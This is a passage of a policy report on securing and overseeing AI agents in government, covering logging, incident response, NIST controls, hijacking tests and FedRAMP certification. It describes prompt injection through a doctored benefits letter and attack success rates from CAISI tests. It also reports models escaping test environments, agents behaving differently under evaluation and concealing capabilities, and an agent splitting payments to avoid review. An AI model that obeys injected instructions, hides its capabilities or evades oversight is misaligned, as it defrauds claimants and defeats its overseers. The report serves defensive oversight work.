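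Delegations are easier to overlook, because in the scenario other agents start to rely on the procurement agent's outputs without anyone deciding that they should. The agencies recommend that every delegation have an expiry date and leave a record of who granted what to whom. If the procurement agent's owner saw that five other agents were relying on its outputs, the owner would have a reason to review it as a high-risk system.

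The tool log would probably show the first sign of the intruder. It might show that the minor tool had changed version, or that the agent began making an unfamiliar type of request just after the tool responded. The agencies recommend logging each tool's results in a form people can read, along with the information the agent retrieved, and setting alerts for unusual behaviour. A central cyber agency could then warn other departments that use the same tool, but under the guidance it would find out only if the first department chose to tell it.

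Approvals provide the clearest evidence. For example, a finance system might show an $80,000 payment made late on a Sunday, and the tool log might show a valid request from a valid account. Only the missing approval would show that no official agreed to the payment. In the procurement scenario, however, the organisation had put the agent in charge of approvals, so there would have been no human approval to check. The agencies recommend that people approve high-impact actions in advance, and that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions those are. Requiring approval gives the organisation a chance to stop an attack and creates a record that can reveal one.

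Protecting the logs solves only part of the last problem. The agencies recommend running agents where they cannot write to the logs, and holding any request to delete records until a human has reviewed it. These measures would have stopped the patching agent from deleting the firewall logs. The procurement logs, however, correctly record that the agent approved the payment. The approval resulted from deception, so an investigator would need to see what the agent had read beforehand. The agencies' monitoring list includes users' prompts, the agent's use of its memory and its internal reasoning. They advise organisations to prioritise cases in which a safeguard was triggered or a human refused an action.

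A department also needs some records before anything goes wrong. Saul (2026), who manages the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to incidents, advised at a NIST workshop cataloguing every account, key and delegation that belongs to software, and mapping where data flows. Saul also recommended working out in advance which parts a team can isolate without stopping the service. For the benefits agent, this would mean knowing whether staff can cut off the payment system while claimants continue to upload forms.

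### Why agents are hard to monitor

Even a department with all these records may struggle to understand them, partly because agents delegate work. An agent can start a secondary task or create another agent to handle part of its work, and its operators may not see this happen. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a group of agents that makes an error when approving payments. One agent plans the task, another looks up the information and a third carries it out. Each works within its own limits and keeps its own logs, which makes it hard to tell which agent caused the error or who is responsible for it.

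The same request can also lead an agent to take different actions, because language models involve chance and the surrounding information changes. This makes repeating an event, a standard method of investigation, less reliable. If the benefits agent obeys a particular doctored letter in 3 per cent of runs, and the runs are independent, an auditor who repeats the case twenty times has about a 54 per cent chance (0.97²⁰) of seeing nothing wrong. An organisation that wants to explain what happened therefore has to keep a full record of the original run.

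The six agencies note that long chains of reasoning and the material around them produce huge logs, much of which is repetitive, loosely structured or irrelevant to oversight. Agents can also act faster than people can monitor them. The agencies recommend logging methods that save storage space "without losing critical information", but it is difficult to know in advance which information will be critical. For example, the hidden line in the doctored letter would look irrelevant until someone asked why a bank account had changed.

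Agencies could have other AI systems read the logs. Chris Painter, president of the research organisation METR, told Congress in October 2026 that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on AI to monitor their models during tests because of the volume of data. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports this testimony and adds that the US agencies' October document cautions against relying on AI monitors alone. The May guidance similarly recommends combining automated analysis with human review and using several independent monitors that check one another, but each extra monitor produces more alerts for someone to read.

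An agent may use a tool that runs on a supplier's computers, where the department cannot monitor it. For example, the department's log would show that the benefits agent sent a document to a translation service, but not whether the service kept a copy. The agencies warn that a compromised agent could use tools to smuggle data out, and that a faulty tool could leak it by accident. A department can check what the tool returns, but it needs the supplier's logs to see what the tool did with the data.

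According to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, agents may change their behaviour when they are being evaluated, and some AI systems have given false information or concealed what they can do. An attack rate measured in a test could therefore be lower than the rate in service. The agencies also say that current tests of agents are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions, which can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". These problems strengthen the case for monitoring agents in service. Monitors should also check an agent's account of its own actions, and the agencies recommend comparing what an agent says it intends with what it does.

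The guidance includes no measurements of how many attacks any of these methods catch or how many false alarms they raise. An overseer could use it to check whether a department has a monitor for its agents, but not whether the monitor works.

### Incidents with highly capable agents

Over the summer of 2026, as Johnson recounts, several leading AI developers disclosed that models had escaped from test environments and broken into the systems of real organisations. NIST responded in October with ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which it wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. The full title refers to "super intelligence" (SI), the term US federal documents now use for AI.

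The practices are primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) notes that they apply especially to unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. A benefits office neither trains nor evaluates such agents, and NIST and its partners say only that the practices "may also apply" to organisations that deploy them. In its announcement, NSA (2026) went further and strongly encouraged every organisation that uses SI to adopt the practices, especially those defending national security systems.

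The practices cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Much of the preparation would suit a public agency. NIST and its partners recommend sending an agent's network traffic through a monitored gateway that, where possible, permits only approved destinations. They also recommend building a way to shut the agent down quickly, holding drills and working with independent external auditors. The agencies tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes. The May guidance is mostly about attackers who exploit such mistakes through an agent, but an agent running one of the most capable models could find and use a forgotten password in a shared folder without an attacker's involvement.

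Before restarting an agent after an incident, an organisation should verify that the agent's containment works and strengthen it. Johnson reports that the agencies want senior executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once staff have explained the risks to them. In a public agency, this would give the decision to someone responsible for the whole service rather than to the team under pressure to get it running again.

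### What counts as an incident

NIST and its partners define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the rules or controls its operator set to limit the task or keep humans in charge. It can happen in development, testing or use, and need not affect anyone outside the organisation. A near miss is an event that stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

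This partly fills the gap that Anthropic and Microsoft had described to NIST, where an authorised agent causes harm through its own valid account. A cybersecurity incident in US law is something that happens to information or a system, whereas a control incident starts with the agent itself. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions. Suppose the benefits agent splits a large award into several small ones, so that the payment system pays them without sending any to a caseworker. If nobody told it to do this, it would be a control incident, even though each payment came from a valid account. If the payment system detected the pattern and blocked the payments, this could still count as a near miss.

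The doctored letter falls outside the definition of a control incident. In a footnote, the agencies treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an adversary gave the instruction, so they do not regard it as the primary cause of a control incident. It would probably count as a cybersecurity incident instead, since the legal definition covers violations of security policy. The distinction makes sense for investigators, because a control incident calls for changes to the agent, while a prompt injection calls for a search for an attacker. But both look the same to an official who has just found a set of wrong payments from a valid account.

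The NSA summary adds to the difficulty by describing control incidents as significant actions with real-world impacts "outside of the user's intent". This wording could include the doctored letter but exclude an escape that affected only a test system, even though the full definition covers it. Two departments could therefore classify the same event differently, depending on whether they used the summary or the full definition.

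### Evidence and notification

To tell the two cases apart, an official needs to know what the agent read before it acted. That requires a chronological record of the operator's instructions, the claimant's documents, the replies from tools and the agent's actions. Of the ten practices in the October document, the fifth is to collect, retain and analyse evidence, and the fourth is to validate and secure the monitors that produce much of it.

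Detailed rules for evidence are still some way off. More than 400 people from government, industry and universities attended a workshop on 14 May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring, evidence collection and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users among the areas for further work. In the benefits example, the developer might hold the model's reasoning, a cloud company the network records and the agency the payment history. Unless they agree in advance who keeps which records and for how long, some of the evidence may be missing when an investigator needs it.

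The ninth practice is to notify government. Like the other practices, it is voluntary, so an organisation can follow the document without reporting an incident. Reporting is the last of the five stages, but NIST and its partners want organisations to consult all ten practices throughout an incident rather than follow the stages in order. They also note that some practices may apply only to more severe incidents, and that each organisation should define its own criteria and severity scores beforehand. The agencies name severity scoring as an area for future work. For now, two departments with identical incidents could reasonably reach different decisions about whether to notify government.

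Congress passed a law in 2022 to replace voluntary reporting of cyber incidents with a duty to report them. Under CISA's planned rule, operators of critical infrastructure would have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). The rule was due in September but was still awaiting White House review in November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). Even when it takes effect, operators may not have to report an agent that overpays people on its own initiative, because the duty applies to cyber incidents.

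Departments, like suppliers, have a reason to stay quiet about embarrassing failures. A central agency that relied only on voluntary reports could learn about new kinds of failure and warn others, but it could not work out how often agents fail, because a drop in reports might mean either fewer incidents or less willingness to report them.

### The people affected

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, criticises the October practices for neglecting victims and leaving them "dangerously exposed". The eighth practice is to coordinate with affected parties, and NIST and its partners also recommend a channel through which outsiders can report an incident or supply information. But the criticism still has merit, because the practices are mainly for the organisation whose agent caused the harm. That organisation decides whether to follow them, and they give victims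 no right to be told or to see the evidence.

A public agency could cause an incident or be harmed by one. If a benefits office sent a claimant's payment to a stranger, the claimant would depend on the office to discover the error and admit it. The office would depend on an AI company in the same way if the company's test agent broke into the office's systems. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, includes this second case in a checklist for security teams. It advises them to check whether their organisation's response plan covers a breach caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the organisation owes its customers. An office without such a plan might first have to persuade the supplier that the intruder was the supplier's own agent, using whatever logs the office had kept.

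## US standards and tests for the security of agents

To decide whether a department's agent is secure, an overseer needs criteria to check it against and a way to observe it under attack. In the United States, both come largely from NIST. It publishes a catalogue of security controls, which it is slowly adapting to agents, and its testing centre, CAISI, has measured how often attackers can hijack them. (The centre co-wrote the October incident practices of NIST, NSA and CISA under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.)

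### From a security goal to a list of checks

NIST Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of hundreds of security controls, each a requirement narrow enough for an assessor to check, such as recording certain events or scanning for known flaws. Some controls have blanks that the agency fills in, such as how often to scan. A system's impact level determines its baseline, the set of controls the agency starts with and adjusts to suit the system. Assessors then read documents, interview staff and test the controls. They list what is in place and what is missing, which is easier to act on than a single score.

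NIST wrote its catalogue of controls for information systems in general, so an assessor could confirm that every caseworker in the benefits office has the right permissions without checking the agent's. A control overlay is meant to prevent this by adapting the catalogue to one kind of system. According to NIST, the people who write an overlay can select controls, modify them, fill in any blanks they contain and add guidance on how to apply them.

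NIST announced a series of overlays for AI in August 2025. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the developers of AI systems. The most detailed text so far is an outline for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) prepared for a January workshop. Its examples are software that forecasts when equipment will fail and software that screens job applicants' résumés.

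### Least privilege as an assessor would check it

Each entry in the outline names a control and states whether the moderate baseline already includes it. The entry also lists the relevant stages of the system's life, any assumptions, the changes NIST proposes and the attacks the control addresses.

The outline keeps the catalogue's requirement for least privilege (control AC-6) and explains that it applies to people and to "non-human identities", which include AI agents. Organisations should consider giving each automated service its own identity, and should restrict service accounts to specific data and computing resources. They should also expect the necessary permissions to change over the system's life.

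NIST has not yet published an equivalent entry for agents. Applied to the benefits agent, the same guidance would lead to checks like these:

| What the assessor checks | Evidence | A result that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has its own identity | The list of accounts and keys | Two agents log in with the same key |
| It can read only what the task requires | Its permissions in the tax database | It can search every taxpayer's earnings |
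| It can change only what the task requires | An attempt, on a test copy, to alter bank details using the agent's account | The payment system accepts the change |
| Its permissions still fit the task | Dated reviews and a history of changes | Nobody has reviewed them since launch |

An assessor can answer all four questions without tricking the model. The attempt to alter bank details is especially informative because it shows what a hijacked agent could do, whatever method the attacker used.

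Other parts of the outline would be harder to transfer. It covers 11 sample controls, six of which are outside the moderate baseline. NIST adds guidance to all 11 but does not change the wording of any requirement, so an assessor can ask better questions but has few new requirements to enforce. NIST fills in a blank for only one control, vulnerability scanning, which should take place at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on risk.

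For one sample control, the outline suggests checking input data for unauthorised commands much as security software checks for SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. Instructions to an agent are harder to detect than database commands, which follow a strict grammar, because they can be any sentence in any language. Another candidate control on NIST's list would restrict inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. A benefits office could require a particular format, but it could not limit inputs to trusted senders. These weaknesses matter less for the systems in the outline, such as a program that scores résumés, which can misjudge an applicant but cannot send money.

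NIST also assumes that the systems have a moderate impact level, though it says it will revisit this. The benefits agent in the earlier example was high-impact because of a single high rating, for integrity. An agency with such an agent would have to start from the high baseline and work out for itself how to apply the overlay.

### Progress on the agent overlays

NIST originally hoped to issue its first draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. By January 2026 it had the outline and planned to publish full drafts of an introductory volume and the predictive AI overlay by the end of June. The volume on agents, which would cover both single agents and groups, was to be the last of five. NIST expected to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

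The project appears to be behind schedule. In October 2026, the web page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed the single-agent and multi-agent overlays as "proposed use cases", and the only overlay text on it was the January outline. That month's update announced a name change, following an executive order of 29 September that made "super intelligence" the standard federal term.

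An assessor therefore has no finished federal overlay to check an agent against. Agencies will not have to use the overlays when they are ready, since NIST describes them as a resource that organisations can use as much or as little of as they like. The underlying controls do bind federal agencies, and cloud services are certified against them too. An agency that gave its agent needless access to the tax database would already be breaking the rule on least privilege. But agencies have no agreed way to apply the other controls, such as those on logging and testing, to a system that chooses its own actions.

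The overlays also depend on NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, another unfinished document. NIST builds the overlays by matching attacks in the taxonomy to controls in the catalogue, so an attack missing from the taxonomy could easily be missing from the overlay. The January outline used the 2025 edition. On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft of the next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) says the new edition focuses on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them. Comments are open until 18 December.

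Shared names for attacks could help a central agency before any overlay exists. If five departments reported the doctored letter under the same name, the agency could count the cases together. The taxonomy provides these names and describes countermeasures, but the agency would still need a separate method to grade how well a particular agent resists the attacks.

### Agent identity

Least privilege is difficult to enforce if an agent borrows a caseworker's login or shares a key with other agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The project would be run by the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, a part of NIST that builds sample systems from commercial products for others to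 copy. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* summarises the questions for industry and government about how an organisation should identify an agent, confirm that it is the right one, and control what it does.

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in the same month to encourage industry-led standards and open protocols for agents. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the identity project is considering several existing standards. These include OAuth, which lets people give a program limited access without handing over their passwords; SPIFFE, which gives running software an identity that other software can verify; and the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains another candidate standard, published a white paper on AI and digital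 identity in October 2025 and used it in its reply to NIST's request on agent security, as it explains in *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026).

With these standards, the benefits office could replace its shared key with a separate account for each agent and a pass that opens one claimant's record for a few minutes. The log would then show which agent acted and on whose behalf. This would not stop the doctored letter, but tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from might help. Hogan Lovells reports that NIST wants to do this as part of the same project. If the payment system had a record that new bank details came from an uploaded letter, it could hold the change until a caseworker had called the claimant.

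The project does not aim to manage outside agents from untrusted sources, though later stages may. Public agencies will need a way to manage them, since a claimant may well use an AI agent to fill in a form. WorkOS, which sells identity software, points out that NIST also leaves open how permission should pass from one agent to a second that it creates, and then to a third that the second calls.

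NIST has continued the work in blog posts. In *Back to the Future*, published in August, Fisher (2026) drew on public comments on the concept paper and warned that many of the problems had troubled identity systems for decades. A follow-up in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026), covered the design of the systems that manage agents' identities. An auditor could already apply the older lessons, for example by checking for shared keys, without a new standard.

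### The hijacking test of January 2025

Controls can limit the damage from a hijacked agent, but only a test shows how easily someone can hijack it. CAISI published an early US government test of this kind in January 2025, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes experiments on an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had done well in earlier tests of resistance to hijacking. The model is now long out of date, but the lessons about testing still apply.

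The testers used AgentDojo, a free framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack, and gives the agent tools for each. In every scenario, the agent receives a legitimate task from its user and comes across data containing an attacker's instructions to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

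The strongest attack already in use succeeded 11 per cent of the time, so the agent looked fairly secure. CAISI then worked with specialists from the UK AI Security Institute to devise attacks aimed at this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the workspace tasks and tested them on workspace tasks they had set aside, to make sure the attacks worked more generally. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the three other settings, so an attacker might not need to know much about the target office.

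Both figures are for the same model. The 11 per cent measured how well it resisted familiar attacks, which its developer could have prepared for, and an overseer who saw only that number would have badly misjudged the risk. This is a serious problem for any scheme that relies on a fixed set of test questions, because a supplier can improve its score each year while its product remains easy to hijack in new ways.

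CAISI also found that an average success rate can hide the results that matter most. Across five of the attacker's tasks, attacks succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average, but the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The agent ran a malicious script in a high proportion of attempts, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer. Data theft succeeded less often but would do great harm. A benefits office should therefore ask for separate success rates for attacks that change a bank account, disclose a medical file or misfile a letter.

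### Repeated attempts and clean results

CAISI then tried each of the five attacks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. The earlier calculation for fifty doctored letters works for any number of attempts. If each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance of success per attempt | After 25 attempts | After 100 attempts |
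|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% |
| 5% | 72% | 99% |

At a 5 per cent success rate, which may look tolerable in a test report, someone who sends 25 letters has about a 72 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

With p at 57 per cent, the formula predicts near-certain success after 25 attempts, but CAISI observed only 80 per cent, probably because the attacks differed in difficulty. If one attack always works and another never does, their average success rate is 50 per cent whether each is tried once or 25 times, but the formula would give almost 100 per cent after 25 attempts. Testers should therefore apply the formula to each kind of attack separately. It can also underestimate the risk, because it treats every attempt as equally good, while a real attacker learns from failures and improves the letter.

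The same arithmetic applies to a test in which every attack fails. Suppose testers submit 300 doctored letters, in independent runs, and none succeeds. The true rate could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that fits the result at 95 per cent confidence, they look for the value of p at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

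The test therefore rules out rates much above 1 per cent. But at 1 per cent, someone who sends 25 letters still has a 22 per cent chance of getting through. To lower the bound to 0.1 per cent, the testers would need about 3,000 clean runs. That is feasible for software that can run overnight, but a lot of work for people who check each result by hand.

If all 300 letters used the same trick, the result also provides almost no information about a different one. The increase from 11 to 81 per cent in CAISI's tests came from better attacks, and repeating the old attacks any number of times would not have revealed it.

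### A competition against 13 models

About a year later, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* described a much larger exercise that addressed this problem by recruiting many attackers. The security company Gray Swan invited the public to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. The agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts, and every model had at least one successful attack against it. CAISI analysed the data with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers.

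The headline result shows that none of the models was immune, but it does not measure a typical attacker's chance of success. Each model faced roughly 19,000 attempts on average, so even a success rate of 0.02 per cent would very probably produce at least one successful attack. The result is also not directly comparable with the 81 per cent from 2025, because the competitors, tasks and attacks were different.

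The differences between models are more useful to a government buyer. Some models were hijacked far more often than others, and the more capable models were not consistently safer. A department that chose the model for its benefits agent on capability alone could end up with one that was easier to hijack. Developers have since released newer models, so the ranking is out of date, but a central tester could repeat the comparison and share the results with every department.

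The competition also suggested a way to make such testing cheaper. Some attacks worked on many models and in many settings. Those that had beaten the more robust models were especially likely to beat the weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold. A government could therefore quickly screen new products with a collection of attacks that had succeeded against strong models. A product that failed would need no further study, but one that passed would still need to be tested with attacks designed for it. The collection would have to stay confidential because criminals could also use it.

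### The guardrail theorem

Even a very good test cannot settle whether a developer could eventually block every attack. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, argues that this is impossible. His paper *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. *IEEE Security and Privacy* published the paper in May 2026. NIST announced it in June, describing the result as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts.

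The argument starts from several assumptions:

- An organisation has a policy that classes some prompts as unacceptable. It enforces the policy with "checkers", a broad term that covers filters, monitoring, access rules and approval steps.
- A checker accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify.
- Prompts are strings of text, and everything the system does is computation.
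- Prompts can be of any length, and computing power is unlimited. The number of unacceptable prompts is then infinite, because anyone can lengthen one by putting a harmless sentence in front of it.

Vassilev then considers the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n", where x is an unacceptable prompt. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement must be true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts. If the checker could verify it for one of them, a program could search through all prompts and proofs until it found a verified case, then print that prompt. Apart from a fixed amount of code, this program has to store only n, which takes about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits for a million. For a large enough n, the program would be shorter than n and would output x, which contradicts the statement. The checker can therefore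 never verify any of these true statements.

A further theorem drops the assumption of unlimited length. Real models have a context window, a maximum amount of text they can take in at once. Vassilev argues that these windows are so large that nobody could test every prompt that fits, and that possible attacks far outnumber guardrails. The rest of the proof is similar to the earlier one.

Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy, but the proof does not establish that. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about how short a program could produce the prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter would stop it. A system with a single guardrail that refused every prompt would be useless, but no attack on it would succeed. The conclusion needs two further premises, that a useful system must let ordinary language through and that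 harmful requests can always be disguised as ordinary language.

Vassilev supports that premise with examples but does not prove it. Attackers disguise requests as poetry or fiction, escalate gradually over a conversation, or use sentences with several meanings. A question about how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief. Confusing material in retrieved documents can also change a guardrail's decision, which is similar to the case of the doctored letter. Together with the competition, in which all 13 models failed, these examples make the practical conclusion convincing. An overseer should treat it as a well-supported working assumption, since the mathematics alone does not guarantee it.

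### What a one-time certificate can cover

NIST presents the theorem as a reason to abandon "one and done" security. Vassilev recommends that organisations keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against the ones they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The proof doesn't show attackers how to find a prompt that works, so defenders can still make that search take more resources. The aim is for an attack to require more resources than attackers can spend.

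Attacks improve even when an agent stays the same, so a certificate stating that the agent resists prompt injection would go out of date. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies proposes retesting agents after each significant change, but they also need retesting at regular intervals and whenever someone discovers an important new kind of attack.

When an agency continuously updates a system, each new guardrail makes it slightly different from the version that testers examined, and could block legitimate claims or open a new weakness. The agency would need to rerun at least a standard set of tests after each update, much as software companies do before they release a new version.

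Findings about permissions can stay valid for longer, because a limit built into the payment system applies no matter what a letter persuades the model to attempt. Vassilev counts access rules among the guardrails, but the proof does not show how a prompt could create a permission that another system withholds. A certifier could confirm such a limit once, and the agency could then monitor it for changes. The agent could still misuse the access it has, for example by proposing an award to someone not entitled to one.

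For the rest, an attack success rate is more informative than a pass. A report on the benefits agent might state that on 1 December, testers made 3,000 independent attempts to change a bank account, using a named set of attacks, and that none succeeded. A buyer could calculate that the success rate for those attacks was probably below 0.1 per cent, and that someone who sent fifty such letters would have at most about a 5 per cent chance of success. The office could then decide whether that risk was low enough to let the agent pay small awards without a caseworker.

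## Certifying the cloud services that US agencies buy

If a benefits office rents its AI agent as a cloud service, the supplier runs the model and keeps many of the logs on computers that the office cannot easily inspect. Every other agency that buys the service has the same problem. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), created in 2011 and part of the General Services Administration, lets agencies share the work of checking the service. An assessor examines the service, FedRAMP reviews the evidence and issues a certificate, and agencies across the government can rely on that certificate.

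Until 2026, FedRAMP called this finding an "authorization". According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, far too many people took the word to mean that somebody had accepted the risk on behalf of the whole government. "Certification" is more accurate, because each agency must still decide whether a service is safe enough for its own purpose.

FedRAMP has two routes to a certificate. The newer one, 20x, began as a pilot in 2025 and relies heavily on automated checks. The older one, Rev5, closes to new applicants in June 2027. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported in November that the AI search company Perplexity was the first to complete the full 20x process at Class C, the most common grade. ChatGPT and Gemini for Government held pilot certificates, and nearly 100 products, including some from Anthropic, had begun the process. At least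 one certified product, Vanta's, is built around agents. *Vanta's Cloud Offering Achieves FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* (Edwards, 2026) describes it as an "agentic trust platform" that helps agencies with compliance.

The Consolidated Rules for 2026 now govern both routes. They become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). Existing certificate holders have some extra time, and for many of the rules, 20x holders have until their first independent assessment that starts after that date.

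### What the class of a certificate means

FedRAMP used to label certificates low, moderate or high, the same words that agencies use for the impact levels of their own systems. In May 2026, it replaced them with Classes A to D to keep the two apart. A class mainly reflects how much evidence the supplier provides and how rigorous it is. FedRAMP (2026) sets these requirements for 20x certificates:

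| Class | Nearest old label | Recent independent assessment | Automated checks of each security indicator | Record of past results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (new entry level) | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| B | Low | Required | At least one, recommended | Recommended |
| C | Moderate | Required | At least two | At least 6 months |
| D | High | Required | At least four | At least 18 months |

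A service too new to have the required record can qualify if its supplier has the checks in place and commits to building that record.

The benefits agent in the earlier example was a high-impact system, so Class D evidence would suit it best. In early November, however, no service had a 20x certificate at Class D, and FedRAMP is still developing a pilot for that class. The office could look for a service with a high-level certificate from the older route, or use a Class C service and add its own protections. FedRAMP leaves that decision to the agency.

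Class A gives an agency much less to rely on. A supplier can qualify with a recent report from SOC 2, a private scheme for auditing companies' controls, if it also explains how it meets seven of FedRAMP's indicators and several other rules. The seven do not include the indicators for least privilege or authenticating software accounts, two of the protections an AI agent most needs. FedRAMP advises agencies not to use a Class A service for more than 12 months unless the supplier is seeking a higher class. FedRAMP announced updates to the Class A rules on 3 December.

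### How a supplier gets an agent certified

The supplier first decides what the assessment will cover. Under FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), the assessment must include everything likely to handle federal customers' data or affect its security. For the benefits agent, this would probably mean the hosting, the agent's memory, the logs and any tools the supplier provides. If the supplier rents the model from another company, it must explain how and why it uses the model and how it limits the risk. Since November, FedRAMP's public Marketplace has listed such third-party resources and shown which have their own certificates.

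FedRAMP does not cover software that a supplier delivers for an agency to install and run itself. An agent that works through a caseworker's browser could therefore be part of a certified service, while a similar agent installed on the caseworker's computer might not be, even if both used the same model.

The supplier then shows how the service meets FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), a list of 46 outcomes in ten groups. Several are directly useful for agents. The supplier must apply least privilege to both people and software accounts, grant permissions only when needed, and keep central logs that are hard to tamper with. If an account with powerful permissions behaves suspiciously, the supplier must disable or otherwise secure it.

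None of the 46 indicators mentions AI, agents or prompt injection. A service could in principle satisfy all of them and still have a model that followed the instructions in every doctored letter. One indicator requires automated testing of changes as the supplier deploys them, and a careful supplier could include hijacking tests, but FedRAMP does not require them. Because FedRAMP links most of the indicators to controls in NIST's catalogue, NIST's planned control overlays for agents could eventually help fill this gap.

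Suppliers submit much of the evidence as JSON, a structured text format that software can read, instead of long Word documents. Each package of evidence describes the service, records the supplier's security decisions and includes a sample of the reports that agencies will receive later. Agencies must have tools that can read these files. If a flaw appeared in a widely used component, a central team could search hundreds of packages for that component, which would be very slow with Word documents.

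The supplier must have checked the package within the previous seven days. Classes B to D also need an independent assessment from the previous three months. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) tells assessors to examine the protections themselves, including the code where appropriate, not just documents or screenshots. A Class C service needs a new assessment at least once a year. In the benefits example, an assessor could read the code that separates one agency's agent from another's.

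### When the supplier changes the model

A supplier can replace the model behind an agent without changing anything that caseworkers see. The new model may be easier to hijack, even if it is more capable. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes by their effect on the service:

- A **routine recurring** change, such as an ordinary software patch, needs no notice.
- An **adaptive** change needs notice within 10 business days after the supplier finishes it.
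- A **transformative** change needs notice at least 30 business days before it starts and again at least 10 days before, with further notices afterwards.

FedRAMP gives "adding models to existing approved AI services" as an example of an adaptive change, provided that it does not expose federal customers' data to new services. A new AI capability that affects this data in a different way, for example by training on it, is a transformative change. If a supplier added a tool that let the benefits agent send case files to another company, agencies would have about six weeks' warning. If it only added a new model, they might not find out until two weeks after the agent started using it, and an agent that reads 200 letters each working day could have read 2,000 by then.

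FedRAMP's examples don't include replacing or updating an existing model. Such a change would often be adaptive, but a supplier that updates its model every few weeks might classify the updates as routine, because FedRAMP's routine category includes normal improvements in a regular development cycle. Agencies would then receive no formal notice. The supplier must record how it classified each change and show FedRAMP the records on request, so FedRAMP could check for this practice, but only after the updates were made.

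When the supplier does give notice, it must describe the effect on customers, analyse the business or security impact, and explain how it will check any indicators or controls that the change affects. After an adaptive change, it must also summarise any new risks it has found. It does not have to report a new hijacking rate, and a supplier that never tested the new model against doctored letters could truthfully report that it had found no new risks.

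FedRAMP has good reasons not to approve every change in advance. Suppliers need to fix security flaws quickly, and FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) argues that notices reduce the burden on agencies and let them use new capabilities without undue delay. Requiring prior approval could leave an agency using an old model that attackers already know how to hijack. FedRAMP can still require a supplier to get approval in advance if the supplier is under a formal plan to correct its failings.

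An office can partly protect itself by running its own tests. For example, it could send the same 200 doctored letters to a test copy of the agent every night. If 1 per cent of these attacks succeeded against the old model and 5 per cent succeed against the new one, the nightly average would rise from two to ten. The office could investigate the next morning, without waiting for a notice.

### Shared monitoring after certification

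Every quarter, the supplier gives its government customers an "ongoing certification report". FedRAMP (2026) requires this report to cover changes to the certification data, transformative changes, vulnerabilities the supplier has decided to accept, reportable incidents and the agencies that use the service. The report has no separate heading for adaptive changes, so a new model could be easy to overlook. Suppliers and agencies can also discuss the findings at quarterly reviews.

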